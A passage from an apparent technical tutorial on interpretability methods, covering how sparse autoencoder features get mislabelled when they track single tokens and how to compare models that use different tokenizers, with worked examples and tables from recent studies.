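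Some differences between corpora remain when researchers hold the tokens fixed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six models in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on texts from a given domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Different vocabulary could have produced this gap, so they repeated the comparison on tokens that occur in every domain, and most of the gap remained. In further support, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests after the researchers removed the top 10% of neurons for code, whereas removing a random 10% lowered scores by no more than 16 points on any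 test.

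## Labelling features by the tokens they respond to

Zhou and colleagues linked groups of neurons to whole domains, such as medicine or code. Other researchers try to name each internal unit separately, with labels such as "cold things" or "legal language". They usually take these units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units. For an activation $h$ at one layer and position, the SAE computes

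$$f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. The vector $e_i$ determines when unit $i$ switches on, and $w_i$ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most values to zero, so only a few units are active at any token. Each direction is an SAE feature, and $f_i$ is its activation.

Training doesn't name the feature vectors it produces. Researchers infer a name from the tokens associated with each feature, and they can easily name a feature after a concept when it represents only one token form.

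### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model over a large sample of text, keep the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for this, describes an earlier prompt format for neurons that lists the tokens one per line, each followed by its activation. The group estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. People can check only a small sample of that many labels.

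A label can also come from the model's weights, without any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two scores for every token $t$:

$$\text{input score} = e_i \cdot x_t, \qquad \text{output score} = N(w_i) \cdot u_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the token's input vector, $u_t$ its output vector and $N$ the model's final normalisation. The input score shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on, and the output score shows which tokens the feature promotes as the next one. The two can give different labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output scores picked out almost no clear group of tokens for features in the first layers but did so for over half the features in the last layer. The input scores had the opposite pattern. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output, the two scores gave similar results.

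Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. A random sample of such features from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B includes these:

| Some of the top output tokens | Narrowest label that fits |
|---|---|
| " freezer", " refrigeration", " ice", " cold" | Coldness |
| " your", "Your", and words for "your" in Thai and Lithuanian | "Your" in several languages |
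| " Ex", "ex", "EX", " exh", "exc" | The letters "ex" |

All three meet the definition, but only the first two have tokens that share more than spelling. The tokens in the last row are mostly the beginnings of words with unrelated meanings, such as "exhaust" and "except". The definition is useful for finding features with a coherent set of tokens, but a reader who takes "semantic" in its everyday sense would expect the tokens to be related in meaning, which the definition doesn't require.

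### Labels that claim too much

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, has two automatic labels for feature 9425 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as phrases related to the name "Random", and GPT-4o mini as the word "random" and its variations "in the context of publishing or media".

The second label must be wrong about the context because, according to the catalogue, this SAE reads activations before the first layer. At that point attention has not yet brought in information from other tokens, so the feature can't distinguish a text about publishing from any other text. The labelling model was presumably given passages about the publisher Random House and described those instead of the feature.

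Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, list pairs of features that two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had learned for the same token:

| Token | Label in one SAE | Label in the other |
|---|---|---|
| "operatorname" | Mathematical operators and functions | The string "operatorname" |
| "mathbf" | Mathematical terminologies | Linear algebra expressions |
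| "al" | The word "et" | "Et al." citation abbreviation |

"operatorname" and "mathbf" are formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A feature that responds to "operatorname" will mostly be active in mathematical text, so the label "mathematical operators and functions" describes its top passages well. But a reader relying on that label would wrongly expect the feature to respond also to a plus sign or to the word "cosine".

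The "al" features may look mislabelled because the tokens that activate them differ from the tokens they promote. They come from layer 22 of 26, and Cho and colleagues matched them to "al" by their directions, not by the texts that activate them. A feature that activates on "et" and promotes "al" would fit both labels in the last row. A label should therefore make clear whether it describes the tokens that activate the feature or the tokens it promotes.

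### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho and colleagues wanted to find features devoted to a single word. They took the 20 strongest activating tokens recorded for each feature and calculated two numbers. The gap ratio compares the two highest activations, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}.$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that belong to the most frequent word, after removing leading spaces and capitals.

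Suppose a feature's two highest activations are 10 and 6.5, so its gap ratio is 0.35. " Paris" fills nine of its 20 places, "Paris" three, " PARIS" one and other words seven. Counting the three forms of "Paris" together gives a purity of 13/20, or 0.65. Cho and colleagues required a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a top token with a leading space, so this feature qualifies. If we count " Paris" alone, purity is 0.45 and the feature fails.

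Removing spaces and capitals before counting therefore changes what "single-token" means. A feature that responds only to " Paris" can have the same purity as one that responds equally to all three forms, although the first responds to one token ID and the second to several. The software also grouped words with the same stem. One qualifying feature has the top token "Parks" and also responds to "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". Neither "the token Parks" nor "public parks" describes this mixture of spelling and association.

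The number of features that qualify depends heavily on the criteria:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Leading space required | Features in GPT-2 small | Label contains the top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 81 |

Requiring a leading space removes 91% of the features that pass the other two criteria. Many of these features probably respond to word fragments, which the rule is meant to exclude, but it also removes features that respond to punctuation or to words that open a text. If a display omits spaces, a reader could take a fragment for a complete word and mistake a suffix for a noun.

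The 364 remaining features equal 1.48% of one layer's 24,576 features, but they come from all 12 layers and are only 0.12% of all the features examined. Layer 0 contains 331 of them. The count also depends on the data export, since a second export limited to the top ten tokens gave 164.

The criteria find features devoted to one complete word, so these percentages leave out most features that depend on tokens. Before the first layer, every feature depends only on the token and its position, yet just 1.35% of the features there met the criteria. The others may respond to several words or to fragments.

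Labels contained the top token for 64% of single-token features and 8% of the others, which suggests that automatic labelling often identifies token features. A label that contains the token can still be wrong. Both labels for the "random" feature contain its word, but one adds a context that the feature can't detect. The labels for the other 36% of single-token features may be correct, but they are a good place to look for token features with conceptual names.

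### What happens when a token feature is removed

A token feature is part of the model's computation, and removing it often changes the output. Cho and colleagues tested this on features whose directions were close to one token's input vector, a selection method that works even when the activation data are unreliable. They subtracted $f_i w_i$ from the activation wherever a feature was active and measured the change in its token's logit. They then compared each result with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

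The median changes below are for single-token features. The last column gives the percentage of features whose token ranked no worse than about twice its earlier rank when the researchers applied the output vectors directly to the altered layer.

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Rank kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6 |
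| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5 |

The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but the typical effect was small. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's probability by about a quarter of one percent of its value. The averages are larger because some features have much larger effects than others. For numbers, the mean change was −0.522, and 58% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1. For content nouns, the mean change was −0.063, and 13% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

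In Gemma 2 2B, removing a GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.262 in the last quarter of the layers and 0.020 in the first quarter. Removing features from early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed. When Liu and Deng removed each feature on the text that activated it most, the median change in the top token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for matched features without a coherent set of tokens.

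Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. They describe LlamaScope features as redundant because the token nearly always kept its rank when a feature was removed. But no model in the study had both a LlamaScope SAE and one from another family, so the difference could come from the models. It could also come partly from the measurement, because the researchers selected features by their similarity to input vectors but measured rank with output vectors. Gemma uses the same vectors for both, but Llama 3.1 doesn't, and for that reason alone, removing a feature in Llama might barely affect the rank. Llama also had by far the largest median drop in the final logit, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

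Comparisons within one model are more reliable. Across 627 pairs of features matched by token, ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, while ablating the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 196. For "al" in layer 22, the logit changed by −2.72 with one SAE and by −0.38 with the other. A researcher who switches SAEs should therefore repeat the ablation, even if the new feature has the same label.

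### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Mistaking a token for a concept matters more when the concept is an ability such as reasoning. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that words like "wait", "but" and "let" are also far more common in worked solutions. A feature for "wait" would therefore be more active on worked solutions, even if it didn't represent any reasoning.

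They give a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose an activation has a part of size 1 in the direction of a recurring word, and another part, also of size about 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions that vary with the wording of the argument. Many SAEs minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the feature activations. If the SAE already has exactly these 101 directions, the best activation for a component of size $c$ is

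$$z = \max\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right),$$

with the corresponding rule for negative components. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the word's component falls from 1 to 0.7. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues' bound implies that at most 0.3% of their squared length survives, compared with 49% for the word. This is an idealised case, since a real SAE also learns its directions and might find one that many arguments share, so the calculation suggests a cause but can't show how often it operates.

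Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they ranked features by how much their highest activation differed between 64-token passages of reasoning and of general web text, and kept the top 100. They then inserted each feature's most activating tokens into the web text. Different versions of the test used three single tokens, short phrases, or tokens with their usual preceding words. They measured the rise in activation in standard deviations and classified each feature by its largest rise in any version.

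Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to this test. Both extremes come from layer 22 on mathematics problems, with 45% for Gemma 3 12B and 90% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If we count only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the paper's main results is 23% to 66%. Taking the largest of several results also makes it easier for a feature to count as responding. Many candidates clearly depend on a few tokens, but "up to 90%" overstates how strongly they do.

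For features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects and write counterexamples. A valid counterexample was either a text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its maximum on the original solutions, or a paraphrased solution on which the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", which also occur outside reasoning.

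This is strong evidence against the labels, but weaker evidence about whether reasoning features exist. To count as a reasoning feature, a feature must respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else, so one that responds partly to reasoning and partly to certain phrases would fail. No feature passed, so the results also don't show whether the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, and accept that reasoning may be spread over many features.

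A different training method may reduce the dependence on single words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026) trained SAEs on the average activation over a passage instead of on separate tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and counted those whose most strongly activating passages shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. Only 34.8% of the features in one passage-based SAE qualified, but that was about twice the 17.2% in a standard SAE. After they removed cue words from the texts, the passage-based SAE still detected 66% of the cases in which one approach was abandoned for another, while the standard SAE detected fewer than 5%. This suggests that the model contained some of the information that the standard SAE missed.

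### Good scores on an untrained network

Researchers often score a label by how well it predicts a feature's activations. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads the label and some texts with marked tokens, then judges whether the feature is active on them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a high score shows that the network has learned something.

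"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, while others had random ones. A further control gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features per SAE. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores were near chance only in the control where a token had no fixed vector.

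A random network can get good scores because each token still has a consistent vector, which leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can turn that trace into a feature for the token, and a label such as "the word random" then predicts the feature's activations well. The score is correct, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

To measure how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over token IDs,

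$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total activation in the feature's top examples. A feature that is active on only one ID has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally between " Paris" and "Paris" has 0.69. Unlike lexical purity, this measure keeps the token forms separate. In trained models entropy rose with depth, while in random models it stayed lower, which suggests that their features mostly followed one or a few tokens.

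Heap and colleagues object to using an average label score as proof of learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Trained and random networks were easier to tell apart in the smallest Pythia models, and the paper cites earlier work in which the scores separated them well for one-layer models. It also cites a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does, which is to preserve the structure of its input.

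### Testing a label against token identity

Before writing any test texts, a researcher can list the feature's average activation for each token ID, with spaces and capitals visible. If one ID is far above the rest, the feature may depend on that token. The next step is to find texts for which the token and the concept predict different activations. For a feature that is active on " random", the predictions are:

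| Test | Example | If it follows the token " random" | If it represents randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | "a random sample" | Active | Active |
| Other forms of the word | "Random", "RANDOM" | Inactive | Active |
| Synonym without the token | "chosen by lottery" | Inactive | Active |
| Token in an unrelated sense | "some random guy at the bar" | Active | Weak or inactive |

A feature that combines several forms of the word would be active in the second row but not in the third, and the label "the word random, in any form" would be right. If another form splits into several tokens, the researcher should look for activation at the last one. The last token is also the place to look after forced re-segmentation, which splits an unchanged word into different tokens.

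The tests need texts chosen to challenge the label. Wang, Yang and colleagues score a label by the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of active passages that it matches, $r^+$, and the share of inactive passages that it correctly rejects, $r^-$:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

Random inactive passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to " Paris" but has the label "European cities". All its active passages mention Paris, so $r^+ = 1$. If the inactive passages come from random text and mention no cities, $r^-$ is also 1 and the label gets a perfect score. If the inactive passages are about Rome and Madrid, $r^-$ and the score both fall to 0.

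Examples should also come from the whole range of activations. The strongest 20 may all contain " Paris" while hundreds of weaker ones contain " Lyon" or " France", so a label based only on the strongest would be too narrow. In other cases the weaker examples have nothing in common, and the label describes only a small part of what activates the feature. Sampling passages from each of ten equal bands between zero and the maximum activation would reveal both problems. The researcher can then state the activation range in which the label holds.

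## Comparing models with different tokenizers

Researchers often test whether a result is general by repeating the experiment on a second model, which usually has a different tokenizer. Several quantities then mean different things in the two models, and a feature that follows the token " Paris" can exist only in a model whose tokenizer has that token.

Token IDs can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers, because the same ID can stand for unrelated strings, as in the POPE audit. Raw logits can't be compared directly either, because their zero point is arbitrary. Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, and the same position in a sequence, such as position 12, may hold a different word in each model.

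A logit difference is easier to compare across models because it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which means the same thing in every model. But the difference must be between the same pieces of text in both models.

### One answer as one token or two

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) lists how 14 tokenizers treat numbers. Llama 3.2's tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token, while Qwen 3's splits every number into single digits. After the prompt "20 + 22 = ", the answer "42" is therefore one token in Llama 3.2 and two in Qwen 3.

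Imagine that both models give exactly the same probabilities to the complete answers: 60% to 42, 20% to 47, and 10% each to 52 and 57. A shared script takes the first token of each answer and subtracts the logits:

| Comparison | Llama, first token | Qwen, first token | Qwen, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 against 52 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 42 against 47 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

In the first row, the script compares two numbers in Llama, but in Qwen it compares all answers starting with 4 (80%) with all answers starting with 5 (20%). Llama looks more confident although the two models' predictions are identical. A patching map for Qwen would show only where the model selects the tens digit. In the second row, the script subtracts Qwen's logit for "4" from itself, so the result is zero whatever the researcher patches.

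The answer tokens need to be derived separately from each tokenizer, but the script above could have used the correct IDs for both models and still had this problem.

Another option is to keep only answers that are single tokens in every tokenizer. This preserves the ordinary logit difference but reduces the range of answers that can be tested. With these two models, only the answers 0 to 9 would remain. Each added tokenizer can only shrink the list, and the filter's bias towards frequent words gets worse. If one of the models uses ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text into single bytes, no English word longer than one letter remains.

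Scoring whole answers makes the two models agree in the table, but the score no longer corresponds to a single output direction. In real data, Qwen's score also needs the correction for answers that may continue, because its probability for "4" followed by "2" includes numbers such as "421", for which Llama has a separate token.

We can also add the "4" to Qwen's prompt and compare "2" with "7", which restores a logit difference of 1.10. Qwen then predicts only the units digit, while Llama still predicts the whole number. Adding the "4" to Llama's prompt as well would create the partial token problem.

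### Loss per byte

Losses on ordinary text become comparable when the researcher divides them by the length of the text in bytes. If a model has an average loss of $\ell$ per token, in natural logarithms, on a text with $N_{\text{tokens}}$ tokens and $N_{\text{bytes}}$ bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}\,\ell}{N_{\text{bytes}}\,\ln 2}.$$

The numerator is the total loss on the text, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits. Take a text of 1,000 bytes. Model A's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, with a loss of 3.2 per token, and model B's splits it into 250 tokens, with a loss of 2.7 per token. B has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 675, compared with 640 for A. In bits per byte, A scores 0.92 and B 0.97, so A predicts the text better.

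The same conversion applies to the increase in loss from an intervention. If removing a layer raises the loss by 0.10 per token in both models, the total loss over the text rises by 20 units for A and 25 for B.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, report real values per character. OLMo2 1B had a loss of 2.67 per token on English text, with an average of 4.518 characters per token, so

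$$\frac{2.67}{4.518 \times 0.693} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits per character}.$$

Qwen3 1.7B has a loss of 3.43 nats per token on Chinese text, which at 1.415 characters per token is 3.50 bits per character. That is four times the English value, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The values per byte are closer, at roughly 1.2 bits for Chinese and 0.85 for English.

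Bits per byte doesn't give a fair comparison between languages, because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this when setting the amount of training text for each language. Bits per byte works best for comparing two models on the same text. Because it averages over the whole text, it can't replace a score for a particular answer.

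### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

A more thorough solution is to compute each model's probabilities for the next byte. The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given byte, but the partial token problem distorts these sums when the prompt ends inside a word. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, OLMo2 1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor".

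Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call this distortion tokenization bias. Their remedy is to consider every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced for a text with this beginning. The last token of such a sequence may run past the end of the prompt. For "yummy", one tokenizer allows "yum" and "my", but also "yum" and "myu", and even "yum", "m" and "yum" (the start of "yummyum"). If $x$ is the string and $C(x)$ the set of these covering sequences, then

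$$P(x) = \sum_{t \in C(x)} P(t), \qquad P(\text{next byte is } b \mid x) = \frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}.$$

The tokenizer encodes each finished text in only one way, so the sequences can't overlap and adding their probabilities doesn't double-count anything. Token healing would find the first two sequences for "yummy" but miss the third.

In the arithmetic example, this method adds Llama's probabilities for "42" and "47" to get 80% for the byte "4", the same probability that Qwen outputs directly. Both models then have log-odds of 1.39 for the first digit and, after a "4", 1.10 for the second.

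The difficulty is finding the covering sequences at a reasonable cost. Phan and colleagues search backwards from the end of the string. For each possible last token, the tokenizer determines all the earlier ones, which leaves few combinations to check. Hayase and colleagues use another property of BPE: a token sequence is valid if every neighbouring pair in it is valid. Far enough from the end of the string, only one encoding is possible, so the alternatives form a small tree at the end. They measured how many tokens a model must process to correct the end of a random 100-character excerpt:

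| Method | Average tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization, no correction | 23.51 |
| Phan and colleagues | 72.99 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing shared beginnings | 25.61 |
| Hayase and colleagues | 24.24 |

By comparison, they estimate that Vieira and colleagues' exact method would need about $2 \times 10^{30}$ tokens. A single correction now takes little computation, but a researcher who wants a probability for every byte must repeat the extra computation at each one. Phan and colleagues also report high memory use. The pairwise rule fails for Unigram and WordPiece, the two main alternatives to BPE.

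Both methods are exact only if the model gives no probability to sequences that its tokenizer would never produce. In practice the error seems small. Hayase and colleagues' converted OLMo2 had a loss of 0.87 bits per character, close to the original model's 0.85. Predicting characters without the correction gave a loss of 6.94. In Phan and colleagues' tests, scores from bytes and tokens mostly agreed within a point on knowledge questions. They differed more when the model had to write a longer answer. On GSM8K, for example, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 15.1% to 12.5%.

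Converting to byte probabilities works better for comparing models' behaviour than for studying their mechanisms. A byte's probability is a sum over several token sequences, so a researcher has to apply a patch to each sequence, and the result no longer corresponds to one output direction. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) offers an intermediate method, which calculates one model's probabilities for tokens from another BPE tokenizer. The calculation is exact and takes little compute if the first vocabulary contains the second. Otherwise, the researcher can use a slower exact method or a fast approximation.

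### Changing the segmentation of the same text

These methods make measurements comparable, but the models still differ in ways other than tokenization. A stronger test of whether tokenization causes a result is to use the same model and text and change only the tokens. For instance, a researcher can split " Paris" into " Par" and "is" and give the model the token IDs directly, since the tokenizer would put the word back together.

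Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Broken Tokens?* with three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either into single characters or randomly into smaller tokens. The table gives the average share of the original score that each model kept.

| Model | Random split (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
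| OLMo2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. OLMo2's score on ARC Easy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when its input was split into single characters. In general, performance fell as the tokens got smaller.

Grouping digits from the right instead of the left raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Each number still takes four tokens, so unlike Singh and Strouse's commas, the regrouping doesn't shift the rest of the prompt. Because the positions match and Llama's weights are public, a researcher could patch activations between the two versions of a prompt.

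A model may treat an unfamiliar segmentation as a misspelling. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word in normal tokens and the correct word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both could repeat the intended word in over 90% of cases, so they evidently recognised the words but not that the spelling was correct.

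Splitting a prompt into single characters matters most for the text the model then generates. Base models given such prompts wrote words like "Yoou" and "haviin", as if imitating misspellings in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models usually answered in normal English, but only when a template separated the question from the reply. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small model without that separation, the share of common English words in its output dropped from 79% to 7%.

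The store sentence has no such separation, because the name continues the sentence. If a researcher splits the words before the name, the model may expect another fragment instead of " Mary", so a smaller effect would not prove that the original result depended on particular tokens. It is safer to split one word than the whole prompt, leave the answer in its normal form, and check the option mass again.

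### How a model puts the words back together

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a text's normal tokens inside models that are reading it as single characters. At each layer, it compares the activation at every character with the model's input vectors and lists the five best-matching tokens. The recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. The table gives each model's score at its best layer, as a range over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

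| Model | Accuracy lost with single characters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 95.7 to 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51.1 to 55.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 55.9 to 71.2 |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the number of tokens recovered doesn't explain the difference between families. How early a model recovers them may matter more. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy.

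To test whether the models used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's output direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers but hardly changed when it began in the late ones. This supports their account, although starting early is also a bigger intervention because the removal continues through all later layers. In a second test, they blocked attention between characters of the same word. Doing so in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models.

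In patching experiments, a model may therefore process a split word differently at first and then in the usual way. The early part of the patching map should change, because the model has to assemble the word before using it. To test whether the later mechanism is the same, researchers should compare the maps from the word's last token onwards, after the layers that assemble the word.

If an effect survives the new segmentation, it doesn't depend on that particular token ID. If the effect disappears, the result is less informative, because the cause may be the lost token, a failure to recover the word, or the model's reaction to apparent misspellings.

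### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Training a separate model for each tokenizer avoids unfamiliar segmentations, because each model learns from the tokens its own tokenizer normally produces. Altıntaş and colleagues did this for 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The models share an architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the token vectors, and were trained on the same mixture of data in five languages. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies started with the same vectors. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the original Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models can't be used for this comparison because their data, training and architecture also differ.

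They tested the models on simple questions that nearly all of them could answer, then on versions with typing errors, missing accents or unusual formatting. The score is the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so lower is better:

| Tokenizer | Accents and other diacritics | LaTeX | Unicode styling | Average of all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
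| XGLM | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster has the best average, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens learned from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it benefits from encoding a word the same way with and without a leading space, but they didn't test that explanation separately. The TokenMonster model also did worse on the unaltered questions.

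XGLM's advantage over Llama 3.2 comes from its tokenizer, which converts decorative characters to plain ones before they reach the model. Without the Unicode column, both models average about 0.23. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 also have equal averages, but one does better on accents and the other on LaTeX.

Besides their tokenizers, the models differ in how much text they trained on and how many parameters they have. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, which was roughly 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer but 471 with Gemma 2's. Results from four additional models trained on equal amounts of text suggest that the amount of text affects accuracy on the original questions but doesn't explain the differences in robustness. Lopardo and colleagues note that the models also range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary requires more token vectors. Since existing tokenizers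 differ in many ways at once, the suite can show that the choice of tokenizer matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

Lopardo and colleagues tested the same models on a wider set of benchmarks. Average accuracy varied by only 4.5 percentage points, but accuracy on one test of analogies ranged from 36 to 82%. They also calculated 29 statistics for the tokenizers of 159 models, such as the number of tokens per word. None reliably predicted accuracy across languages, tasks and groups of models, so researchers have to measure a tokenizer's effect by experiment.

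These studies measured accuracy, but the trained models are public. Running the same patching experiment on several of them would test whether a mechanism depends on the tokenizer more directly than comparing commercial models would. The models are small, which limits the choice of tasks. Lopardo and colleagues also released models in five languages that vary vocabulary size while keeping the rest of the design fixed, which can help isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

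### Agreement between ordinary models

Most researchers will still compare models that differ in architecture and training data as well as tokenizer. If such models agree, the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one tokenizer, provided the tokenizers split the text being studied differently. Pythia and MPT-7B-8k use the same tokenizer, so their agreement can't rule out a tokenizer effect. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 have different vocabularies but divide ordinary text by nearly the same rules, so finding the same mechanism for " Paris" in both wouldn't show that it is independent of the leading space. The two tokenizers do split numbers differently, so a shared mechanism for addition would be more informative.

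Disagreement is harder to interpret because any difference between the models could be responsible. Suppose a researcher finds a head for moving carries, like the one in the earlier addition example, in Qwen but not in Llama. A reasonable next step is to split Llama's numbers into single digits. If a similar head then becomes important in Llama, the tokenizer is a likely cause of the disagreement. If none does, tokenization may still be the cause, because Llama learned to add while reading numbers in groups of three digits.

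## Running token-matched controls and reporting them

Researchers can also test for token effects within a single model. These tests are worth running even when both answers are single tokens, because the model may be biased toward one of them regardless of the question. The logit difference then reflects this bias as well as the model's answer.

### Signal and offset

Let answer $a$ be right for one prompt and answer $b$ right for its partner, as with France and Italy for " Paris" and " Rome". Call the model's preference for the right answer the signal $s$, and its constant preference for token $a$ over token $b$ the offset $o$. If we always subtract the wrong answer's logit from the right one's, the two prompts give

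$$D_a = s + o, \qquad D_b = s - o.$$

The offset changes sign because $a$ is the right answer in the first prompt and the wrong one in the second. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$s = \frac{D_a + D_b}{2}, \qquad o = \frac{D_a - D_b}{2}.$$

If the differences are 4.0 and 1.0, the signal is 2.5 and the offset is 1.5. Running only the first prompt would overstate the signal by 60%, and running only the second would understate it by 60%.

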